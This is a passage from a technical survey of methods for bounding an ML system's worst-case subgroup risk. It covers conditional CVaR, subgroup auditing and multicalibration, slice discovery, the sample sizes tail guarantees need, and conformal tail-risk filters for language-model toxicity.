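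The objection looks too strong. When risks vary continuously near the threshold, the CVaR formula is flat at its minimum, so an error of size e in η changes the result only by order e². A separate correction for η is then unnecessary, even if the published proof has gaps. If many contexts tie at the threshold, the formula has a sharp corner at its minimum and errors in η matter more. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle that case by adding a little random noise to the predicted risks.

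Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the usual methods for preventing overfitting can smooth away small regions of high loss, and so understate the worst case. Li and colleagues found this in one of their experiments, where μ̂ missed the most extreme losses.

### Results for drug doses and satellite images

The warfarin data cover 4,788 patients, whose best doses of the blood thinner can differ by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the square root of the dose, and let Z include everything recorded about a patient. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models at every subgroup size, which supports using the simplest one. But all four did badly in the tail, where the loss at α = 5% was up to six times the average.

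Ordinary CVaR could not have shown that this was a problem with particular patients. If every patient's error came from the same normal distribution, the worst 5% of squared errors would average 5.6 times the overall mean by chance alone, while the CVaR of the conditional risk would equal the mean. A ratio of six in the conditional risk therefore suggests that the models predict poorly for some kinds of patient.

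The satellite experiment tested whether the measure can help choose a model for future data. Each model assigns an image to one of 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues evaluated four models on images from 2013 or earlier, with Z made up of location, region, year, cloud cover and the true label. They then checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models started from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

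| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa | Loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had the lower average loss, and the models had nearly the same accuracy. CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower worst-case loss over subgroups, and the difference grew as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the later images, most clearly on those from Africa.

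The result is less convincing than it looks. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of 1.6, and Li and colleagues rescaled its confidence until the loss matched the worst of the other models, intending to put it at a disadvantage. But if the rescaling made its predictions less confident, it also shrank the tail, because a model with low confidence never has a very high loss on a wrong answer. A model that gave all 62 types equal probability would have a loss of 4.13 on every image, and so the same CVaR at every α. CLIP WiSE-FT's loss is only 0.30 higher on the later African images than on the earlier images, although its accuracy is 23 points lower, which suggests that its predictions had very low confidence.

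Rescaling confidence does not change which answer a model ranks first, so the accuracy comparison still stands. Li and colleagues also compared two other versions of CLIP WiSE-FT with ImageNet models of similar accuracy, and the CLIP models again had lower worst-case loss and did better later. However, every comparison they highlight is between a CLIP model and an ImageNet model, so the results give little evidence that worst-case loss can rank models of the same kind.

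### Choosing the core attributes

The guarantee covers only subgroups that differ from the whole population in Z, so its strength depends on what Z records. The conversations divided by age and region show the range:

| Core attributes | CVaR at α = 25% | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Age and region | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Everything that determines the loss | 0.30 | 0.70 |

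With no attributes, the result is the plain average loss. Adding an attribute cannot lower it. For example, the risk for each age is an average of the risks for that age in each region, so Jensen's inequality applies again. If Z includes both the input and the correct answer and the model is deterministic, Z determines the loss and the result is ordinary CVaR.

In the satellite data, the worst-case losses were moderate when the core attributes were region and year. Adding the true label raised them sharply for all the models, since some types of land use are much harder to recognise than others. The case for including the label depends on whether the mix of types might change. A region where hard types are common would be a subgroup defined by label, and a worst case computed without labels might not cover it. But a finer Z makes μ̂ harder to learn and lets the opponent combine contexts into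 groups that no simple rule could describe.

A Z that is too coarse causes a more serious problem. If the analyst does not record what distinguishes the patchy chatbot's bad contexts, that chatbot's conditional risk is 1% everywhere and it looks exactly like the erratic one. The same can happen with real data. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where income, location and education also affect the outcome and vary between racial groups.

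To remedy this, they assume a limit, δ, on how far the conditional risk could move if the missing attributes were known. The CVaR can then rise by at most δ. In simulations with a hidden attribute, training with a suitable δ lowered the worst-case loss. But the right δ cannot be determined from the data, because they do not contain the missing attributes. For the patchy chatbot with its contexts unrecorded, δ would have to be 0.99.

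Ordinary CVaR provides an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption. Adding attributes to Z can't lower the CVaR of the conditional risk or raise it above the ordinary CVaR. For the conversations in the table, recording more than age and region could raise it from 0.20 to at most 0.30 at α = 25%. The gap between the two figures shows how much the missing attributes could matter. When the gap is large, as at α = 5%, the guarantee depends on the remaining differences being due to chance.

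The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues can also hold the distribution of some attributes fixed while others shift. They used it to estimate how accurate a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be if doctors ordered a laboratory test more or less often for the same kinds of patient. They held demographics and disease status fixed and looked for the worst subgroups that differed only in who received the test. At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. In the worst subgroup containing 39% of patients, the rate was 23%, the same as at a second hospital with a similar patient population. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subgroup.

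## What changes when the subgroups must be describable?

A bound on the CVaR of conditional risk covers every large enough collection of contexts, even one that nobody could describe without listing its members. A less demanding goal is to protect only the subgroups defined by rules from a fixed class. The class might contain every combination of recorded attributes, such as "over 65 and rural", or every yes/no rule that a small neural network can compute.

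Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, argue that some such restriction is necessary, because otherwise anyone could call an imperfect classifier unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, make a similar point with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor might complain that the forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

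### Auditing a class of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues start from a class G of rules, each of which sorts people into members and non-members of a group. A classifier is fair to within γ if

mass of the group × |rate in the group − overall rate| ≤ γ for every group in G.

The rate can be the share of people the classifier accepts, or its false-positive rate. For the false-positive rate, the mass includes only people whose true label is negative. For a chatbot, the rate can be the failure rate.

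Multiplying by a group's mass weakens the guarantee for small groups. With γ = 0.01, the failure rate of a group that makes up half of all users can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. A group of 5% can differ by up to 20 points, and the guarantee sets no limit for a group of 1%.

The number of cases an audit needs depends on the *VC dimension* of G, the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. Estimating the product for every group at once to within ε takes about VC/ε² cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. With d yes/no attributes there can be 2^d groups, but the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to d. Because ε is the error in the product, measuring the gap of a 5% group to within 10 points requires an ε of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which makes 1/ε² equal to 40,000 before multiplying by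 the VC dimension.

### Why auditing can take too long

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains a good enough rule, without assuming that any rule is perfect.

The connection is simplest when the overall failure rate is 50%. Take a group of mass m with a failure rate of 50% + β, and predict failure for its members and success for everyone else. The members contribute m(1/2 + β) correct predictions. For the overall rate to be 50%, non-members must fail less often, and they contribute (1 − m)/2 + mβ. The prediction is therefore right in a fraction

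1/2 + 2mβ

of cases. If a group of 10% fails 90% of the time, for example, the prediction is right 58% of the time. The group with the largest product of mass and gap is also the best predictor of failure, so finding one means finding the other.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are distributions on which no polynomial-time method can audit all conjunctions of attributes, or all groups defined by a linear threshold. Trying every group also quickly becomes impractical, because 30 yes/no attributes have over a billion full combinations.

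In practice, any learning method that predicts failures well on a given dataset can serve as an auditor. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor on crime data with 18 protected attributes. They trained classifiers that kept some useful accuracy and had roughly equal false-positive rates across all groups defined by a linear threshold on those attributes. But when such a heuristic finds no unfair group, it may have missed one.

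### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues study systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is *calibrated* on a group if, among members who receive the prediction v, the average true probability is v. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. For example, if half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly won't, a predictor that gives everyone 50% is calibrated on the group.

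*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated to within ε on every group in a class C, leaving out at most a fraction ε of each group. If C contains a rule that identifies the people who will repay, the predictor can no longer assign them a 50% chance of repaying. Every group in C must have mass at least α, and the tolerance is the same for all of them, so the guarantee excludes groups below a fixed size rather than weakening gradually as groups get smaller.

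The training algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It looks for a group in C whose members with similar predictions have an average outcome noticeably different from those predictions, corrects the predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such groups. This takes about log|C|/(ε^5.5 α^1.5) labelled cases, so adding groups requires little extra data, but halving ε multiplies the data needed by about 45.

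*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups may grow as the error tolerance ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. Its error measure weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so keeping the error within 10 percentage points for a 5% group again requires ε = 0.005, or 8 million cases before constants and logarithms. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds exponents of 4 and 5 for some quantities with two or three levels, where checking one level depends on the levels before it.

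Multicalibration is also as hard to compute as weak agnostic learning, but it sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any starting predictor, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error is at most 6ε higher.

An accurate prediction that a group will see failures 30% of the time does nothing to reduce those failures. It can, however, fix a weakness in the evaluation of finished models, where a poor second model μ̂ can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the average of μ̂ is within ε of the actual average loss on every group in C, which is a weaker condition than multicalibration. Then for every group in C with mass at least α,

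average loss ≤ average of μ̂ + ε ≤ CVaR_α(μ̂) + ε.

The CVaR of the predictions plus ε is then a valid bound for every group in the class, even if μ̂ is inaccurate on other groups.

### Letting a second model choose the weights

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use describable groups in training. Their method, ARL, adds a second model, the adversary, which takes a person's features and label and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. Person i then gets the weight

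1 + n f_i / (sum of all f),

where n is the number of people. The main model learns to minimise the weighted loss, the adversary learns to maximise it, and the two take turns. The objective is equivalent to the ordinary average loss plus an average under the adversary's weights.

ARL has no minimum group size. An unrestricted adversary could put all its weight on the single example with the highest loss, so ARL protects against outliers by keeping the adversary simple. A linear adversary worked best in the experiments.

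Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. None of the methods used group labels in training or tuning. The AUC for the worst-served protected group was as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO of Hashimoto and colleagues | The same DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
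| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat both versions of DRO on all three datasets. Lahoti and colleagues see no notable difference between ARL and ERM on COMPAS, but ARL scored 1.6 points below ERM there, which is more than it gained over ERM on either of the other datasets.

Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS data contain too little information about who belongs to which group. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. This is weak evidence, because always guessing the largest group can also give high accuracy. The COMPAS labels are also known to be noisy. When they flipped labels at random in the Adult data, ARL and DRO with α = 20% did about equally well until more than 20% of labels were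 wrong, after which DRO's performance dropped sharply.

### CVaR over named groups

Auditors sometimes know every group but have too many to test one by one. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) consider groups formed by combining attributes such as sex, age and race. They measure the gap between each group's rate and the average rate. With |G| groups of equal size and independent samples, any reliable test of whether the largest gap is zero or at least ε needs on the order of |G|/ε² samples.

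Their alternative is to test the CVaR of the gaps, which is the average gap in the worst fraction α of the groups by weight. (They write the level as 1 − α.) If α is small enough to include only one group, the CVaR is again the largest gap.

Their theorem applies to pass/fail losses and a finite list of known groups, none with a weight above α. For groups of equal weight, the test can tell a CVaR of zero from one of at least ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of

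√|G|/(αε²) + 1/(α²ε⁴)

samples. They also proved that independent sampling from equal groups cannot improve on the growth with √|G|.

The test needs fewer samples because it estimates the variance of failure rates across groups, using pairs of cases from the same group, rather than each group's rate. If all groups have the same failure rate p, both cases in a pair fail with probability p². A higher probability means that failures cluster in some groups. The variance is at least α × CVaR², so the test reports a problem when its estimate exceeds αε²/2. A random sample of n cases from |G| equal-sized groups contains about n²/(2|G|) such pairs, so the first ones appear when n is around √|G|.

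If the auditor can instead choose groups at random and draw two cases from each, they need on the order of 1/(α²ε⁴) samples, however many groups there are. This version also requires that no group's weight exceed a small constant times ε⁴.

A positive result does not identify the groups. Because the gaps are absolute values, it also does not show whether those groups do better or worse than average. The method saves data only when there are many groups. With α = 10% and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives fewer samples than |G|/ε² only when there are more than about 11,000 groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that the method may overlook groups that are uniquely rare.

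Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) describe the equivalent for training in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*. Their method minimises the average loss over the fraction of groups with the highest losses, so that a few outlier groups cannot dominate.

### Four harmed groups compared

Suppose a chatbot's developer records ten yes/no attributes of each user, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. The chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, except with one harmed group. Consider four possibilities for that group:

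- **Rural group:** older women in rural areas who use a phone, a combination of four attributes. They make up 6.25% of conversations and have a failure rate of 30%.
- **Tiny group:** people with one exact combination of all ten attributes. They make up 0.1% of conversations, and the chatbot always fails them.
- **Dialect group:** speakers of a dialect that shows in their wording but is unrelated to the ten attributes. Their share and failure rate are the same as the rural group's.
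- **Allergy group:** people who ask for recipes without mentioning an allergy. Again the share is 6.25% and the failure rate 30%, and nothing in the data identifies them.

| Method | Rural | Tiny | Dialect | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over conversations, α = 5% | Covered, bound 56% | Too small | Covered, bound 56% | Covered, bound 56% |
| Audit of attribute combinations, γ = 0.01 | Caught (0.017) | Missed (0.001) | Missed | Missed |
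| Multicalibration on the same combinations, minimum mass 5% | Predictions accurate | Too small | Missed | Missed |
| Largest gap over 1,024 groups | Caught (0.27) | Caught (0.99) | Missed | Missed |
| CVaR over 1,024 groups, α = 5%, ε = 0.1 | Caught (0.27) | Missed (0.02) | Missed | Missed |

These results assume enough data and, for the audit and multicalibration, a successful search. ARL gives no bound for any of the four groups. If its adversary takes the text as input, it could give more weight to the dialect group, but it could not single out the allergy group.

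Only the CVaR over conversations works without the attributes, but like any bound on pass/fail losses, it doesn't depend on how the failures are spread. It also covers the allergy group only if the grader learns about the harm, because a grader who sees only a well-written recipe would record a pass.

### Searching for failing groups of prompts

To find the dialect group, an auditor needs rules that use the text. Researchers call the search for such groups *slice finding*. Early methods relied on recorded categories, but *BehaviorBox* (2025), which compares language models, notes that the data may lack the right categories. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a group that is as coherent as possible and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. Li and colleagues suggest that the core attributes could be a natural-language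 description of the input, which would let a tail bound cover such groups.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether automatic methods can describe groups that are already known to fail. They looked for groups in which a model gets at least a third of the answers wrong, and recorded each group's *coverage*, its share of all errors. Coverage is closely related to the audit of Kearns and colleagues, because

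mass × gap = overall failure rate × (coverage − mass).

The rural group, for instance, accounts for two thirds of the failures, which gives 0.028 × (0.667 − 0.0625) = 0.017.

On 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill, GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which contained 38%. Automatically prompting a language model with the failed problems came close to describing the known groups, but an earlier automatic method based on clustering did not.

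People can help search for subgroups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chooses which errors an annotator should check for membership in a group. In toxic comment detection, it reached competitive accuracy on several groups using 2–10% of the membership labels.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically writes test questions and groups the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (correlation 0.864), and the paper interprets this as a sign that their failures are more varied. But a clustering method might produce more clusters just because it has more errors to sort.

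Any group found by a search needs to be tested on fresh data, because some groups will look bad by chance, as some of the erratic chatbot's contexts did.

Searches can also miss prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of showing no failures in five runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) runs each prompt five times, then trains a model to predict which prompts would fail if run more times, based on their wording, meaning and similarity to one another. Testers can then use their remaining runs on those prompts.

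## How much data does a tail guarantee need?

Only the worst α fraction of a sample carries much information about the tail. Suppose the 1,000 chatbot conversations with an average loss of 0.15 are a random sample from a much larger set. The CVaR at 5% is then estimated from the worst 50 conversations, and the estimate is about as uncertain as an average of 50 losses.

With the threshold η at the (1 − α) quantile of the losses, the estimate is η plus the sample average of (loss − η)₊ divided by α. If losses lie between 0 and 1, (loss − η)₊ is at most 1 and is zero except in a fraction α of cases, so its variance is at most α. The average over n cases therefore has a variance of at most α/n. Dividing the average by α divides its variance by α², which gives at most 1/(nα). The standard error is then at most 1/√(nα), compared with at most 1/(2√n) for an ordinary average.

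For the chatbot, the 95% margin of error is about 0.01 on the average loss of 0.15 and about 0.09 on the CVaR of 0.70. The CVaR estimate is also slightly too low on average, because it uses whichever η gives the lowest value on the sample.

### Error bounds for estimated CVaR

Cai and colleagues give a bound that holds for any sample size n of at least 25 log(2/δ). If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

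|estimated CVaR − true CVaR| ≤ √(3 log(2/δ)/(nα)) + 15 log(2/δ)/(nα).

This result comes from Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023). *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves it for the lower tail of rewards, and replacing each loss with 1 minus the loss carries it over to the upper tail of losses. The proof treats each loss as a quantile at a random level and separates the error in where the sample's tail begins from the error in averaging the losses beyond that point. After division by α, both errors are of order 1/√(nα).

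Brown (2007) gave an earlier bound in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. Wang and colleagues point out that it requires continuous losses, which rules out tied scores, and that some later proofs appear to need the same condition without stating it. In *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019), the probability of a given error also falls exponentially with nα. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived bounds that were usually tighter than Brown's in their experiments.

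The table gives the sample sizes needed for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The first column uses the bound above for CVaR and Hoeffding's inequality for the average. The second uses a normal approximation with the largest possible variance, which gives a more realistic figure but no strict guarantee.

| Quantity | Guaranteed | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 738 | 384 |
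| CVaR at 10% | 64,500 | 15,400 |
| CVaR at 1% | 645,000 | 154,000 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 6.45 million | 1.54 million |

A particular system may need far fewer cases than the worst case requires. For the chatbot at 5%, the normal approximation gives about 3,000 conversations, a tenth of the worst-case number. That is still far more than the 41 needed to estimate its average loss.

No estimator can remove the factor of 1/α in general. Cai and colleagues prove this by comparing two pass/fail systems with slightly different failure rates, both below α. If α is 1% and the failure rates are 0.5% and 0.55%, the CVaRs are 50% and 55%. In 10,000 tests, the first system fails about 50 times and the second about 55 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the results hardly distinguish them. Whenever nα is at least 1, every estimator has an error of at least order 1/√(nα) on some distribution, with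 a probability that does not shrink to zero as n grows.

Comparing systems by CVaR also takes more data than comparing them by their averages. Wang and colleagues studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. In the worst case, its total shortfall is larger by a factor of order 1/√α when measured in CVaR than when measured in the average.

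### Tests with no failures

A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Passing all n tests therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Dividing by α turns this into a bound for every subgroup of mass at least α:

| Clean tests | Overall failure rate | Groups of 10% | Groups of 1% | Groups of 0.1% |
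|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

So the earlier target of at most 1% failures in every group that makes up 0.1% of conversations requires an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and showing this takes about 300,000 tests with no failures. If the developer could identify the group and test it directly, 300 tests with no failures would be enough. A random sample of 300,000 conversations contains about 300 from any group of that size, but without a label to identify them, the developer has to test the other 299,700 too. The result then covers all such groups at once.

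A system that only just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of running 300,000 tests without a failure is only 5%, compared with 74% if the rate is 1 in a million. A single failure does not rule out a guarantee, but it raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would have needed 474,000 tests. The developer must also fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good enough has a greater than 5% chance of approving a system that misses the target.

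The general CVaR bound requires about 121 million tests to reach an error of 0.01 at α = 0.1%. It covers any distribution of losses between 0 and 1, including those where the tail estimate varies most, and the number of tests required grows as 1/(αε²) for an error of ε. A clean test record is evidence that failures are rare and the variance is therefore small, so the number required grows only as 1/(αt), where t is the acceptable failure rate.

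### Why wider balls learn more slowly

A developer who trains on a worst-case risk also has to estimate it from data. Duchi and Namkoong worked out how fast this is possible for the Cressie–Read balls with parameter k, when losses lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. Up to logarithmic factors, the best method's error on the least favourable distribution shrinks as

n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)), where k\* = k/(k − 1).

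This rate applies both to estimating the worst-case risk of a fixed model and to finding the model that minimises it. For k of 2 or more, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much. For k = 1.25, halving the error takes 32 times as much.

The slower rates come from rare, large losses. The worst-case risk depends on the average of (loss − η)₊ raised to the power k\*. When k = 1.5, k\* is 3, so a loss that exceeds η by 10 counts as much as a thousand losses that exceed it by 1. If the losses have a heavy tail, a few cases can determine most of the result, and a sample may not include them.

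Suppose a system's loss is 1 in 0.1% of cases and 0 in the rest. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no bad cases, and the estimated worst-case risk is then zero for every divergence ball. The table gives the true worst-case risks, with each ball's radius set to cover every subgroup that makes up 5% of the population. It also gives the risks when bad cases are ten times rarer, where a sample of 10,000 has the same chance of missing them all.

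| Set of distributions | Bad cases 1 in 1,000 | Bad cases 1 in 10,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups of mass 5% (CVaR) | 0.020 | 0.002 | 4 times |
| Chi-square ball (k = 2) | 0.14 | 0.044 | 4 times |
| Cressie–Read ball, k = 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 8 times |
| KL ball (limit as k falls to 1) | 0.53 | 0.40 | No fixed multiple is enough |

With the KL ball, the opponent can multiply the probability of a very rare case by thousands while using little divergence, so cases too rare to appear in the sample still matter. Ten times as much data reduces the error from missing these cases by only a quarter.

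These rates describe the least favourable distribution for each sample size. For one fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in the trained model's parameters eventually shrinks as 1/√n, and that one can compute confidence intervals. Both results require that the problem is smooth and has a unique solution, and that the loss raised to the power 2k\* (the sixth power when k = 1.5) has a finite average.

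The constants in Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample bound are too large for planning a test. For a fixed model, a chi-square ball covering groups of 5%, and losses between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only with about 3.5 billion cases or more. When the model is trained, the bound also grows with the number of parameters d, roughly as √d for smooth losses. They leave open what the best possible dependence on d is.

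### What else has to hold

All these sample sizes assume independent draws from the base distribution P. Suppose 10,000 conversations come from 100 users, and each user's conversations either all pass or all fail. The sample then contains only 100 independent tests, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. The draws must also follow P. A clean run on prompts that testers invented gives a bound only for the distribution of invented prompts, which may be quite unlike what users type.

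The grader has to measure the loss correctly. If the recorded loss differs from the true loss by e on average, the CVaR can be wrong by as much as e/α. For example, suppose a grader passes harmful answers in 0.1% of all conversations. At α = 1%, the true CVaR could be 10 percentage points higher than the one computed from the grades. Collecting more data with the same grader would not reduce this error.

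The loss must also have a known upper limit. Suppose an agent that makes purchases for its users loses $1 million in one session out of 100,000 and nothing in the others. The average loss is $10 and the CVaR at 1% is $1,000. A sample of 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of containing no losses, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero. An agent that never lost money would have produced the same sample, so no other estimator could distinguish the two agents from those data.

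If we know that no loss can exceed M, a sample of n sessions with no losses gives a bound on the CVaR. With 95% confidence, at most 3/n of all sessions have a loss, so the CVaR is at most 3M/(nα). For the purchasing agent with M = $1 million, the bound is $30,000, which is valid but 30 times the true value.

Without an upper limit on losses, one has to assume something about losses that nobody has seen. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes light tails, where the probability of a large loss falls at least exponentially with its size. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) allows heavier tails and needs only a limit on the average of the loss raised to some power above 1. Its proof cuts off losses at a chosen level and accounts separately for the chance of exceeding it. The purchasing agent's clean sample would look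 consistent with either assumption, whatever limits one chose.

Finally, the developer must not use the test data to tune the system. Suppose 100 versions of a system each have a failure rate of 3/n and fail on different cases. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so about five will pass, and the developer can release one of them with a false guarantee. If all 100 versions existed before the test, dividing the 5% error probability by 100 corrects for this and raises the bound from 3/n to 7.6/n. No such simple correction exists if the developer repairs the failures and retests on the same cases. In the extreme, a system that had memorised the right answer to every test case would pass them all. For agents that repeatedly modify themselves, Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after each update the agent adopts.

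### Tail-risk control for language models

Some recent methods apply these ideas by filtering a language model's answers while it is in use. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter to keep the CVaR of toxicity below a chosen target. The method needs an automatic scorer and a set of prompts for which people have rated the model's answers. The developer sets the filter as follows.

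1. Generate a set of answers to each prompt and score them automatically.
2. For each possible threshold, discard the answers that score at or above it. Record the worst human rating among those that remain, or zero if none do.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin of 1.64 standard errors.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the total is within the target, provided that it is also within the target at every lower threshold.

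In use, the model generates answers until one scores below the threshold. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the automatic scorer, but a poor scorer makes the filter reject more answers, which takes more computation.

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample in the introduction, but the theorem for their main method is asymptotic. It shows that the probability of meeting the target is at least 95% in the limit, as the number of rated prompts grows. The theorem also assumes that ratings never tie, but all refusals tie with each other because each counts as exactly zero. These ties probably matter only if refusals are common enough to reach the tail.

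Two alternative versions do have finite-sample guarantees, but they are more conservative. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the sample distribution and the true one at every point at once. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 1.75 percentage points, so the bound must allow for another 1.75% of prompts with maximum toxicity. At α = 10%, that can add up to 0.18 to the CVaR. At α = 1%, the bound equals the highest possible toxicity whatever the ratings are.

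The experiment used 10,000 prompts and the model LLaMA 2 7B. A random 60% of the prompts set the threshold and the rest tested it. All three versions met their targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. Even the worst 10% included 600 of the prompts used to set the threshold. A second automatic scorer replaced the human raters, so the experiment did not test the method on human judgments. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee may fail if the distribution of prompts changes.

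*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly and accounts for that control when training the model. Its guarantee requires that the losses be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, and that they move in only one direction as the control setting changes.

A later method, from *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and adjusts the toxicity threshold after every round of use. It computes η + (loss − η)₊/α for the latest round, then tightens the threshold if the result is above the target and loosens it if the result is below. A second rule updates η. For bounded losses, the CVaR of the observed losses over T rounds is at most the target plus C/√T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. Every group that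 made up at least a fraction α of those rounds therefore had an average loss within the same limit.

In tests with Llama 3.2-3B and tails of 10% to 25%, the realised CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1, including when the answers became more toxic over time. A fixed threshold based on the first 1,000 samples rejected far more answers than necessary.

The proven limit is much weaker than these results. With losses between 0 and 1, the proof guarantees an excess over the target below 0.05 only after about 400,000 rounds at α = 10%, and after more than 2 billion at α = 1%. The method also needs the true loss after each round, so a company using it for a chatbot would need reliable ratings of the answers throughout deployment.

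## Does training on the tail help the groups people care about?

Training on the tail is meant to improve a model on the cases it handles worst, while a filter limits the harm that a finished model can do. A developer can check whether training reduced the worst-case loss from the losses alone, but needs group labels to check whether recognisable groups did better. Researchers usually report the group result as *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the labelled group where the model does worst. Often one of the two measures improves and the other does not.

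### One step of training

A model learns in small steps. At each step, ERM takes a batch of cases, works out for each one how a change in the parameters would change its loss (the gradient), and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss. Robust training uses a weighted average instead:

1. Compute the loss of every case in the batch.
2. Find the threshold η for these losses, or use a value fixed in advance.
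3. Ignore the cases at or below η. For CVaR, give all the cases above it equal weight. For the chi-square ball, weight each one by its excess, loss − η.
4. Average the gradients with these weights and move the parameters.

For a batch of five cases, the shares of the step are:

| Loss | ERM | CVaR at 40% | Chi-square, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
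| 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 50% | 75% |

The three easier cases don't affect a robust step, so their losses can rise until they cross the threshold. The weights then change, and the next step may depend on different cases. If the case with a loss of 2.0 belongs to a minority that the model serves badly, the developer wants training to focus on it. But if that case is mislabeled, three quarters of the chi-square step goes towards learning the wrong label.

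### When badly served users leave

The proposal of Hashimoto and colleagues rests on a model of how a group's losses affect its size. In each round, a group keeps a fraction of its users that depends on its average loss, and some new users arrive:

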